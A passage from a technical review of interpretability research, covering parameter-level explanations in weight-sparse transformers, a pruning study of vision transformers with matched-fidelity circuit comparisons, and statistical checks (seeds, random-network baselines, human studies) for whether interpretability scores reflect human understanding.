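Later work on the same models avoids pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed a single weight and left everything else in place, so there was little room for the rest of the model to take on a new role. They tried to explain when each weight matters:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
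2. Ask a language model for short rules that pick out those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".
3. Restore the weight only where a rule applies, and measure how much of the damage this repairs. Then restore it only where the rule does not apply.
4. Accept the rule if the first repair is at least 75%, the second is at most 25%, and the rule covers no more than half of the text.
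5. Test the rule on text that played no part in writing it.

The limit on coverage matters because a rule that applied everywhere would repair all the damage without explaining anything. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed, first on one new sample of text and then under a stricter test on ten samples.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
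| Sparse, from Drori | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference abstract of this research, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), gives rates of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the single-sample column. The stricter test lowers every rate but greatly widens the relative gap, because many of the dense models' apparent successes depended on the particular text used to test them.

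Drori's pair is the closest comparison because the two models share an architecture and training text. But they were not compared at equal performance, and a dense model would normally predict better because its weights are unrestricted. Part of the gap is also expected, since a dense model spreads its computation over so many weights that removing one seldom has a measurable effect to explain. The method also shows only when a weight matters, which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge is not the same as knowing what it computes.

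### The vision study and its control

Zhang made models sparse in a different way, by deleting weights after training. Zhang started with DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The main pruning method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical strength of its input and deletes the weights with the smallest products. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, then trained the pruned models further to recover some of the lost accuracy. Some learned from the correct labels, and others learned to imitate the dense model (distillation).

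This extra training, called finetuning, changes a model even without pruning. Zhang therefore gave an unpruned copy of the dense model the same finetuning on labels. The copy's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 81.6%, while its average confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.89.

The control mattered most for individual neurons. Zhang selected the neurons with the most influence on each class and measured how well they separated that class's images from others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.853 for the original dense model, 0.773 for the finetuned dense model (the control), and 0.791 for the model pruned by 70% and finetuned on labels. The drop from the original model therefore came from finetuning, and pruning reversed a little of it.

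### More modular weights

Zhang first examined the weights, using a measure from Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. It asks how well a network divides into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. An algorithm finds the groups, and the *normalised cut* scores them:

normalised cut = Σ (weight of connections leaving the group / total connection weight of the group's members)

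The sum runs over the groups, and a lower value means the groups are more cleanly separated. Suppose a network has two groups. The connections inside each group have a total weight of 4, and those between the groups have a total weight of 2. Adding up the connection weights of a group's members counts each internal connection twice, once from either end, so the total for each group is 2 × 4 + 2 = 10. The cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4.

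Uneven weights can produce groups by chance, so Filan and colleagues compared each network with copies whose weights they shuffled. If shuffling in the example left a weight of 2.5 inside each group and 5 between them, the cut would be 5/10 + 5/10 = 1. Zhang reports the difference in cut between the shuffled and real networks, here 0.6, as the *modularity gap*.

| Model (pruned models finetuned on labels) | Accuracy | Modularity gap |
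|---|---|---|
| Dense | 83.7% | 0.27 |
| Dense, finetuned | 81.6% | 0.27 |
| 70% pruned | 80.4% | 0.54 |
| 90% pruned | 61.5% | 1.03 |

Pruning doubled the gap and then nearly doubled it again, while finetuning alone had no effect. The cut is a sum over 12 groups, so the change per group is smaller. A gap of 1.03 means the average group sends about 9 percentage points less of its connection weight outside the group than a group in the shuffled network does. For the dense model, the difference is about 2 points.

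Most of the increase comes from which weights pruning removed. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights and kept the zeros in place, the gap for the 90% model fell from 1.03 to 0.48. Very small groups may also contribute, since the cut counts every group equally. Groups with under 1% of a block's units made up 20% of the groups in the dense model and about 40% in the pruned ones, although together they never contained more than 1.5% of the units.

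Filan and colleagues found that pruning tended to make simple fully connected networks more modular than their shuffled copies, but did not have this effect on small convolutional networks. The modularity measure uses only the weights, not how the network responds to inputs, so a change in it is weak evidence about how the model makes decisions. Zhang used circuits to examine the decision process directly.

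### Making circuits comparable

For each of 100 classes, Zhang extracted a circuit that had to reproduce the full model's yes-or-no decision about whether an image belongs to that class. Like the method of Gao and colleagues, Zhang's uses trained switches and replaces the activations of removed units with their averages, but it makes three changes to address problems like those Drori described.

The circuit is trained to match the model's own decision instead of the correct label, because training on labels would reward it for correcting the model's mistakes. Training on labels can also produce circuits that behave in ways the model doesn't. In the visual counterpart of the nonsense task, Zhang searched for circuits that would assign images of an unrelated class to the target class, and found ones that did so with 92.9% accuracy using 19% of the dense model's units.

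Zhang also stopped each normalisation layer from dividing by a smaller number than it did in the full model. In the example with (1, 7) and (1, 1), the layer would divide by 5 in both cases, so the support for the right answer would stay at 0.2. Always dividing by the original number made training unstable and reduced some circuits to nothing.

Finally, Zhang compared circuits at equal *fidelity*, meaning how closely each reproduces its own model's decisions. A circuit can always be made smaller by letting it reproduce the model less well, so sizes are comparable only at the same fidelity. The obvious measure is the percentage of images on which circuit and model agree, but this is misleading if the model rarely predicts the class. Cohen's κ, which has the same formula as error consistency, avoids this problem. Suppose a model assigns 5 of 100 images to a class:

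| Circuit | Agreement with the model | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts the class | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Finds 3 of the 5 images and wrongly adds 1 | 97% | 91.4% | 0.65 |

The first circuit could be empty, yet its agreement is only 2 points lower. The problem is milder in Zhang's test, where half the images belong to the class, but the 90% pruned models miss many of those images. Matching on raw agreement made the distilled 90% model's circuits look about half a point smaller than the dense model's, a difference within the margin of error. Matching on κ made them look 0.84 points larger.

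To match the circuits for each class, Zhang found the lowest κ among them and trimmed the other circuits until their κ fell to that value. For the American alligator, the dense model's circuit had a κ of 0.72 and the least faithful circuit had 0.68, so trimming reduced the dense circuit from 16.7% of the model's units to 15.8%. The target κ averaged 0.69 across classes. If a circuit and its model each classify half the images as positive, a κ of 0.69 means they agree on about 85% of images, so the circuits approximate the models well but not exactly.

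### Circuits that did not shrink

At matched fidelity, the dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of its 74,160 units on average. Circuits in the four models pruned with Wanda were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, or roughly 420 to 620 units. The 95% intervals for these increases all excluded zero, but in each pruned model about a third of the classes had smaller circuits than in the dense one. Pruning also did not make the circuits more separate. In the dense model, 18% of a typical circuit was common to nearly all classes. This share was about the same after 70% pruning and 20% after 90% pruning.

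In a separate comparison with the finetuned dense control, finetuning alone enlarged the circuits by 0.24 points, and pruning by 70% added another 0.58 points. Finetuning therefore accounts for about 30% of the total increase, but this estimate is imprecise because the interval for finetuning ran from just above zero to about 0.5. Zhang repeated the test with 20 classes on DeiT-B, an older model. Pruning again enlarged the circuits, but the effect of finetuning alone was not distinguishable from zero.

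The results for the 90% pruned models need more caution. Their accuracy is about 62%, more than twenty points below the dense model's. Zhang matched the circuits on fidelity, so they reproduce their own models equally well, but the pruned models are much worse classifiers. The pruned models are also more fragile: replacing a random 10% of units with their averages left the dense model with 76% of its accuracy and the 90% pruned models with almost none. They may need large circuits simply because they tolerate so few replacements. When Zhang instead replaced removed units with their activations on another image, the distilled 90% model's circuits were no longer clearly larger than the dense model's, while the distilled 70% model's still were.

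The 70% models are therefore better evidence. After finetuning on labels, the Wanda version was only 1.2 points less accurate than its finetuned control, so both fidelity and accuracy were close to equal.

Even there, the result depends on the method used to find circuits. Without the limit on normalisation, pruned circuits looked slightly smaller than dense ones, but the difference was not statistically clear. The order of the training images mattered more. Showing all the images of the class first, instead of mixing them with others, raised the distilled 90% model's excess on 20 classes from 1.5 points to 6.1. No setting that Zhang tried clearly reduced circuit size, so the safest conclusion is that pruning did not make circuits smaller, though it is less certain that pruning enlarges them.

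Zhang also tested whether the circuits contain what each class depends on, which Drori's results put in doubt for pruned language models. Starting from a model pruned by 70% with no finetuning, Zhang restored some of the deleted weights from inside the dense model's circuit for one class. Restoring a few percent of the network's weights undid 93% of the damage to the classes, measured by the probability of the correct class. Accuracy on alligators, which had fallen from 92% to 48%, returned to 92%. Restoring equal numbers of weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of units undid at most 42% of the damage. These results would be hard to explain if the circuits were only products of the search, though they do not show that every unit plays its original role.

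### Why the two results differ

The studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Gao and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Small language models trained on code | Vision transformers |
| Source of the sparsity | Imposed during training | Pruning after training |
| Share of weights that are zero | Up to about 99.9% | 70% or 90% |
| What is equal between models | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, roughly, at 70% only |
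| What is equal between circuits | Loss on the task | κ with the model's own decisions |
| Size measured in | Edges | Units |
| Main result | About 16 times fewer edges | 4% to 6% more units |

Counting a circuit's weights instead of its units makes pruning appear to simplify it far more. If ten units in one layer feed ten units in the next, a dense model has 100 connections between them. Deleting 90% of the weights at random leaves about 10 connections, but just as many units to understand. When Zhang counted the same circuits both ways, the 90% pruned models' circuits had about one-ninth as many weights as the dense model's, but slightly more units. In the version finetuned on labels, the circuits also made up a slightly larger share of the pruned model's remaining weights, 24.9% compared with 22.8% in the dense model.

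An edge count is still informative, because a unit with four connections is easier to trace than one with 4,000, even if the number of units is the same. But removing weights always reduces the number of edges, so a lower edge count alone does not show that the model's computation is organised more simply.

The choice of what to count cannot explain everything, since Drori counted units and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks. Drori's search left normalisation free, which could have favoured either the sparse or the dense models. When Zhang trained circuits on labels with normalisation free and then fixed its scale, accuracy fell by 22.6 points for the dense model's circuits and 11.3 points for the 90% pruned model's. If language models behave the same way, free normalisation helps dense circuits more than sparse ones, and limiting it would widen the gap that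 Drori found.

Zhang's preferred explanation is that a model that is sparse while it learns can organise its computation around having few connections, whereas pruning removes connections from a computation that is already organised. A dense model often uses one neuron for several unrelated concepts, and pruning does not add neurons to separate them. The sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained had room to separate concepts, because widening a model need not add nonzero weights.

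*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) provides some support for the idea that sparse training matters, although it restricted activity instead of weights. In each layer of its small language model, only 8 of 8,192 neurons could be active at once. Another language model described what activates a neuron, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new text. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 66.7%, so the extra width alone does not explain the sparse model's higher score.

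Sparsity added after training can also work if it creates new units. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximated a weight matrix of a trained language model as the product of two sparse matrices. Each dimension between the two matrices becomes a new unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. With the loss matched to within 0.001, their circuits needed fewer edges and fewer units than those from two other methods of replacing the matrix. Exact factorisations into dense matrices needed more edges, so splitting the matrix without sparsity was not enough.

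Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in GPT-2 small with factorised versions and compared the result with a model they had trained to be sparse from the start. Both had 26.8 million nonzero weights in these layers and nearly the same loss (3.44 and 3.45), but the factorised model needed less than 1% as much training text. On two tasks, the two models' circuits were about the same size. On the other two, removing the sparsely trained model's circuits hardly hurt performance or even improved it, so those circuits had missed the parts of the model that mattered for the task. The sparsely trained model came from a fairly small run without the limits on activity that Gao and colleagues used, so it may not show their method at its best. Still, these results suggest that when sparsity is introduced matters less than whether the method can form new units.

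The difference between language and vision is harder to assess because the tasks also differ in difficulty. Closing a string requires one fact about the preceding code, and 12 units are enough. Recognising an alligator in any pose or setting took nearly 12,000 units in the dense model. A simple visual task might have a small circuit in a sparse vision transformer, and a broad language task might need thousands of units in a sparse language model.

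Two experiments would separate these explanations. Zhang proposes the first, which is to train the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch and measure its circuits in the same way. The second is to apply Zhang's controls to the sparse language models that Gao and colleagues released, counting both units and edges. If the sparse models' circuits still had far fewer units at equal fidelity, neither the choice of what to count nor free normalisation could explain the original result.

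## Checking that a score tracks what people can understand

Small circuits, high Focus and high Specialization are meant to indicate that a model is easier for people to understand. Researchers calculate these measures without testing whether people understand the model, so the link needs separate evidence.

Whether someone can understand a model also depends on who they are. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability only relative to a stated user, such as an expert, a group of people or another AI. It works out the case of a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time to reason. For this user, the model has to meet three conditions that a high Focus score doesn't guarantee: it has to apply each concept as the user does, its output has to depend only on those concepts, and its rules have to be short enough to follow.

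Tests with people are expensive, so it makes sense to check first that a score is stable across training runs and higher for a trained network than for an untrained one. A score that fails either check is not worth testing with chemists.

### Training seeds

Training usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes both, and two runs with different seeds produce different networks. A claim about an architecture is a claim about the average over such networks, so its uncertainty has two sources:

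(standard error)² = variance between seeds / number of seeds + variance between inputs / number of inputs

This simple version assumes that every model is tested on the same inputs and that the effects of seeds and inputs are additive. Suppose the score has a standard deviation of 0.03 between seeds and 0.2 between molecules.

| Trained models | Test molecules | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.030 |
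| 1 | 40,000 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 0.014 |

Training four more models halves the error, while testing ten times as many molecules barely reduces it. A researcher who tested one model on 4,000 molecules and ignored the variance between seeds would report a 95% interval of about ±0.006, when the true uncertainty is about ±0.06. That variance also can't be estimated from a single model.

Variation between seeds can also reverse rankings. If architecture A's true average is 0.04 higher than B's and both vary between seeds as above, B would score higher in about 17% of comparisons using one run of each, and in about 2% of comparisons using the average of five runs of each. Intervals are also wide with very few runs, because the spread itself is uncertain. A standard 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average with three runs, 1.2 with five and 0.5 with twenty.

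A good report gives the score of every trained model, followed by an interval that covers the uncertainty from both the models and the molecules. One way to calculate the interval is the bootstrap, which randomly draws models and, separately, molecules with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting scores. When comparing two architectures, each repeat should use the same molecules for both, since a difficult molecule may affect both. The bootstrap tends to understate the spread when there are only a few models, which is another reason to list their scores individually.

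In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) studied class selectivity, which measures how much more strongly a unit responds to one class of image than to the others. They trained 20 networks for every setting and, for ordinary training, reported an average selectivity of 0.35 ± 0.0007 and an accuracy of 51.57% ± 0.18. Some scores therefore barely depend on the seed, but establishing this requires repeated training.

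*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between circuits found with 40 different seeds. Those seeds controlled the random deletions used in the search, not the training of the network, so the result shows that the search is repeatable on one network. A newly trained network could still have a different circuit.

### Other inputs and other settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits depend on the inputs used to find them. Using three simple language tasks and three small language models, they resampled the inputs 100 times and repeated the search each time. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.561. At that similarity, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14.

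Circuits from newly generated datasets (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799) were more alike than those from bootstrap samples. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more stable than its individual connections. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because new datasets also contain sampling noise. The bootstrap may have reduced the similarity further by leaving out about 37% of the inputs and repeating some of the rest.

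Part of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the average effect. With a faster approximation that many circuit searches use, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Head deviations come from actual ablations, so they avoid the approximation error, but they still vary between inputs.

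The settings of the search mattered even more. On a task that asks Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for a later year than the one given, two versions of one search method found circuits of 10 and 28 connections. The circuits shared only 3 connections (Jaccard similarity 0.086). Yet they disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of inputs, so neither was preferable on error rate.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average similarity over at least 100 resamples exceeds 0.8. The corresponding check for Specialization and Focus is whether the ranking of architectures stays the same after a change from zero to mean ablation, from five heads to three or eight, and from 10% of nodes to 5% or 20%.

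A change in the result can reflect a real difference in what the model is doing rather than an error. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the variation between batches of similar inputs with a better search method. Results also varied between differently worded prompts, because different templates tended to activate different circuits. In that case, averaging over more prompts gives a steadier number that may not describe any single circuit well.

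Attention heads can also have different roles on different data. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on a broad range of text. One head, which earlier research had identified as measuring the width of a line, also linked the two parts into which the model splits a year such as 1776, and the parts of long words. Another head seemed to pick out the item that does not belong. In 185 invented sentences that listed five cities, one of them foreign, as belonging to one country, the country's name attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text.

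Specialization and Focus describe a model on one dataset, and an architecture's lead on that dataset may not carry over to another. For example, a head that appears to specialise in nitro groups on a toxicity dataset might do something quite different on peptides.

### Networks with random weights

A stable score may still measure something present before training. To check, researchers can calculate the score for a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the score reflects what the network has learned, it should be clearly different for the random network.

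*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making such tests routine. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the social situations in the photographs. The paper lists similar results from most kinds of interpretability research, including circuit discovery, where a method produced a plausible explanation of a random network.

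One of the clearest examples is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry, or feature, represents one concept. Researchers often score these features automatically. A language model explains what activates a feature, then uses the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated it.

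Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The trained and random versions of the largest model had similar scores, but the gap was wider in small models. Scores were near chance in a control that gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared.

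A random network still gives the same word a similar vector each time, so many features respond to one particular word. An explanation like "responds to the word *river*" is easy to write and check, and it may be correct, but it does not show that the network learned anything. Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models did differ in how widely a feature's activity spreads over different words. This spread rose in later layers of trained models, as we would expect if the features became more abstract, while most features in random models stayed tied to one or a few words.

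Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on making targeted edits to the model. However, one version was not a purely random baseline. Each of its dictionary entries only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value, so the learned component could be up to three-quarters as large as the random one.

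They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features so they could check the answers directly. One popular type of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variation in the data but closely matched only 3 of the features. A similar test would suit graph transformers. A researcher could generate molecules whose label depends on a known group of atoms, then check whether high Focus goes with finding that group.

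A score that beats a random baseline can still mislead if it gives every feature equal weight, as standard scores do. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated hundreds of autoencoders and found that the features contributing most to a model's activity were systematically harder to interpret, which equal weighting hides. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8% of the activity on an input.

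### Choosing a suitable null

Shuffling takes less work than building random networks, but it can make a test too easy to pass. *PhysSAE* (2026) tests whether networks trained to solve equations from physics represent particular physical quantities. These quantities vary smoothly in space and time. Shuffling their values destroys the smoothness, so every smooth quantity passed a shuffling test easily. The study instead compares each network with five untrained networks and at least 15 trained on other equations. A result counts only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of these networks' scores.

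The shuffled baseline for Focus has a similar weakness. It accounts for the graph's links but removes any pattern that the atoms' starting vectors produce. For example, an atom with an unusually large vector could receive extreme attention scores from many heads even before training, so the heads would agree more than the shuffled ones without having learned to. Calculating Focus for untrained networks on the same molecules would reveal this agreement.

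A random network can be a weak baseline for Specialization. Its predictions hardly depend on the input, so removing a head may barely change the loss, and its Specialization will be close to zero. A trained network would score higher simply because its heads affect the loss more. The effective number of heads is a fairer test because it does not depend on the total effect. If 32 head deviations were random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, about 16 would be positive, and their effective number would be about 10. The effects in a trained model with 32 heads would count as concentrated only if their effective number were clearly lower than that.

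A formal test needs surprisingly few random networks. If B is the number of random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If a trained network outscores all 20 random networks, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. This shows only that the score reflects training. Two architectures could both pass this test even if the difference between their scores were due to chance.

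*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends narrower nulls, such as randomising one block of a network or using a partly trained copy. For a hybrid like GPS, a researcher could randomise the attention heads and leave the message passing intact. If Focus stayed the same, it would not depend on what the heads had learned.

### Tests with people

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger or more accurate networks have units that people find easier to understand. They chose nine image models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and drew about 84 units at random from each. For each unit, online workers saw nine strong and nine weak examples, then chose between two new images. This was the older kind of test that Colin and colleagues later examined.

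Thirty people saw each unit, and over 1,900 people took part. With photographs as examples, they chose correctly about 80% of the time for all the models, where guessing would give 50%. The models' accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people did no better on units from the more accurate models. They did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. When the researchers replaced the example photographs with synthetic images designed to activate the unit, people did worse on every model, and their scores may have fallen as model accuracy rose.

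The 80% figure also makes the units look easier to understand than they are. In the standard test, the two new images were the most extreme in the dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models using images from the 99th percentile of activation, performance fell sharply. With synthetic examples, it fell almost to chance. The units people understood best in the standard test were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder one.

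These results have two weaknesses. The intervals cover variation between units but not between training runs, because there was only one network of each kind. The chance level of this test can also differ between models, as Colin and colleagues found.

Zimmermann and colleagues also looked for a statistic that could replace human participants, because testing every unit in GoogLeNet would cost about $25,000. They measured how rarely a unit is active and how tightly its activity clusters in one part of the image, but neither reliably predicted how well people understood the unit. Specialization and Focus rely on a similar intuition that concentrated activity is easier to understand, so they also need to be tested against human understanding.

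For a graph transformer, chemists could study the important heads and atoms for a set of molecules, then predict the model's output for new ones. They must predict this output even when they think it is wrong. If the model is 90% accurate, a chemist who ignores the explanations and answers correctly every time will match 90% of its outputs. Using equal numbers of molecules that the model gets right and wrong would reduce this chemist's score to 50% on a yes-or-no task. A comparison group should see randomly highlighted atoms, because any highlighting might help people or give them false confidence.

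Such a study would need about 1,100 answers per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 75% and 80%, and more if each chemist gives many answers. It would also need several trained models of each architecture.

### Matching human concepts

Concepts that people have already labelled are a cheaper substitute for human participants. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for the combination of labelled concepts that best matched the inputs activating each neuron, measuring the match with Jaccard similarity. One neuron in an image model matched "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They then calculated the model's accuracy on the inputs that activated each neuron.

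A scene-recognition model tended to be more accurate when the neurons that better matched human concepts were active (r = 0.31). This correlation accounts for only about 10% of the variation in accuracy between neurons.

The relationship was reversed (r = −0.60) in a language model that classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The concepts were mostly individual words and parts of speech, which are too simple for solving the task properly. A neuron that matched them well was probably using a shortcut, such as treating the word "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction. Mu and Andreas conclude that the relationship between interpretability and performance depends on which concepts the search includes.

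The same could happen with molecules if a head attended to the harmless chlorine atom in the earlier example. It would match the concept "contains chlorine" perfectly and be easy to understand. The explanation would be useful because it exposed the mistake, but the predictions would be less reliable. So a positive correlation with accuracy is not a suitable test of whether a score measures understanding.

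### Raising the score on purpose

The comparisons so far are correlations, and architectures differ in many ways at once. A more direct test is to train the same architecture to have a higher or lower score and see what else changes. Leavitt and Morcos did this with the selectivity index:

selectivity = (average response to favourite class − average response to other classes) / (sum of the two)

A unit with an average response of 3 to cats and 1 to everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Leavitt and Morcos multiplied the network's average selectivity by a constant and added the result to the training loss. They could set the constant to reward or penalise selectivity.

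| Training of ResNet18 on small images | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| Moderate penalty | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| Stronger penalty | 0.12 | About the same as ordinary |

Even the smallest reward for selectivity lowered accuracy, and the largest reduced it to about 25%. On an easier set of images, another network could lose 60% of its selectivity with no effect on accuracy.

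The penalty could shift a network's selectivity from single units to combinations of units, where the index would not detect it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combinations. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the selectivity had not simply shifted to them.

The experiments show that networks don't need highly selective units to perform well, but no people took part, so whether people understand selective networks better remains untested. Rewarding selectivity may make a network both easier to understand and less accurate. Since training for a high score may also change accuracy, the problem of comparing models at matched accuracy arises again.

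Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, intervened on a network's structure instead. They built small networks from two modules of 25 neurons each, and each module received one handwritten digit. The correct answer was one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module only whether that digit was odd or even.

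The researchers varied the fraction p of possible connections between the modules. The standard measure of structural modularity for this network is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when every connection between the modules is present and approaches 0.5 as the last ones are removed. Researchers would usually call a network with a Q of 0.4 very modular, but here such a network still has about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways: how well each digit could be read from a module's activity, how much performance depended on the module, and how its activity varied with each digit. All three remained low even when Q was above 0.4, and rose sharply only when almost no connections were left.

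Specialisation was also stronger when the modules had few neurons and weaker when the two digits tended to be the same, although these conditions had little to do with modularity. If larger networks behave similarly, a small graph transformer might have more specialised heads than a large one because it has less spare capacity. These were toy networks with two modules, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The agreement between the three measures is still a useful precedent, because it makes the result less likely to depend on one definition of specialisation.

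Researchers could combine these experiments with a human test by training one graph transformer design with several strengths of reward for Focus, using several seeds for each, and asking chemists to predict the models' outputs. If Focus measures how well people can understand a model, the chemists' predictions should improve as Focus rises, at least among models of similar accuracy. If they don't, the training would only have made the heads agree more.

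### A checklist for a reported score

1. Who is supposed to understand the model, and what should they be able to do as a result? "Locate the atoms behind a prediction" is a claim that someone can test, while "more interpretable" is not.
2. What does the formula respond to besides the property in its name? Look for effects of the number of heads, the scale of the loss, the size of the graph and the type of attention, and check whether an average hides the most influential parts.
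3. How did the researchers remove each component, and do the results hold with another replacement?
4. Do the models have similar accuracy, and similar confidence if the score uses cross-entropy loss? Did they have the same training data and equal opportunity for tuning?
5. How many models of each architecture did the researchers train, and does the interval include the variation between them?
6. Does the ranking survive a second dataset and reasonable changes to the settings?
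7. What score do random sets of nodes, random groups of dimensions and untrained networks get?
8. Does altering the selected heads or nodes affect predictions more than altering others like them?
9. Can the method also find an explanation for something the model does not do, as pruning did with the nonsense task?
10. Have people used the explanations to predict the model's behaviour, including its mistakes and less extreme cases, and did they do better than a comparison group?
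11. If someone trains a model to raise the score, do people understand it better, and what happens to its accuracy?
12. Does the conclusion go further than the evidence? Without a positive answer to question 10, a score can support a claim about a network's structure but not about how well people understand it.
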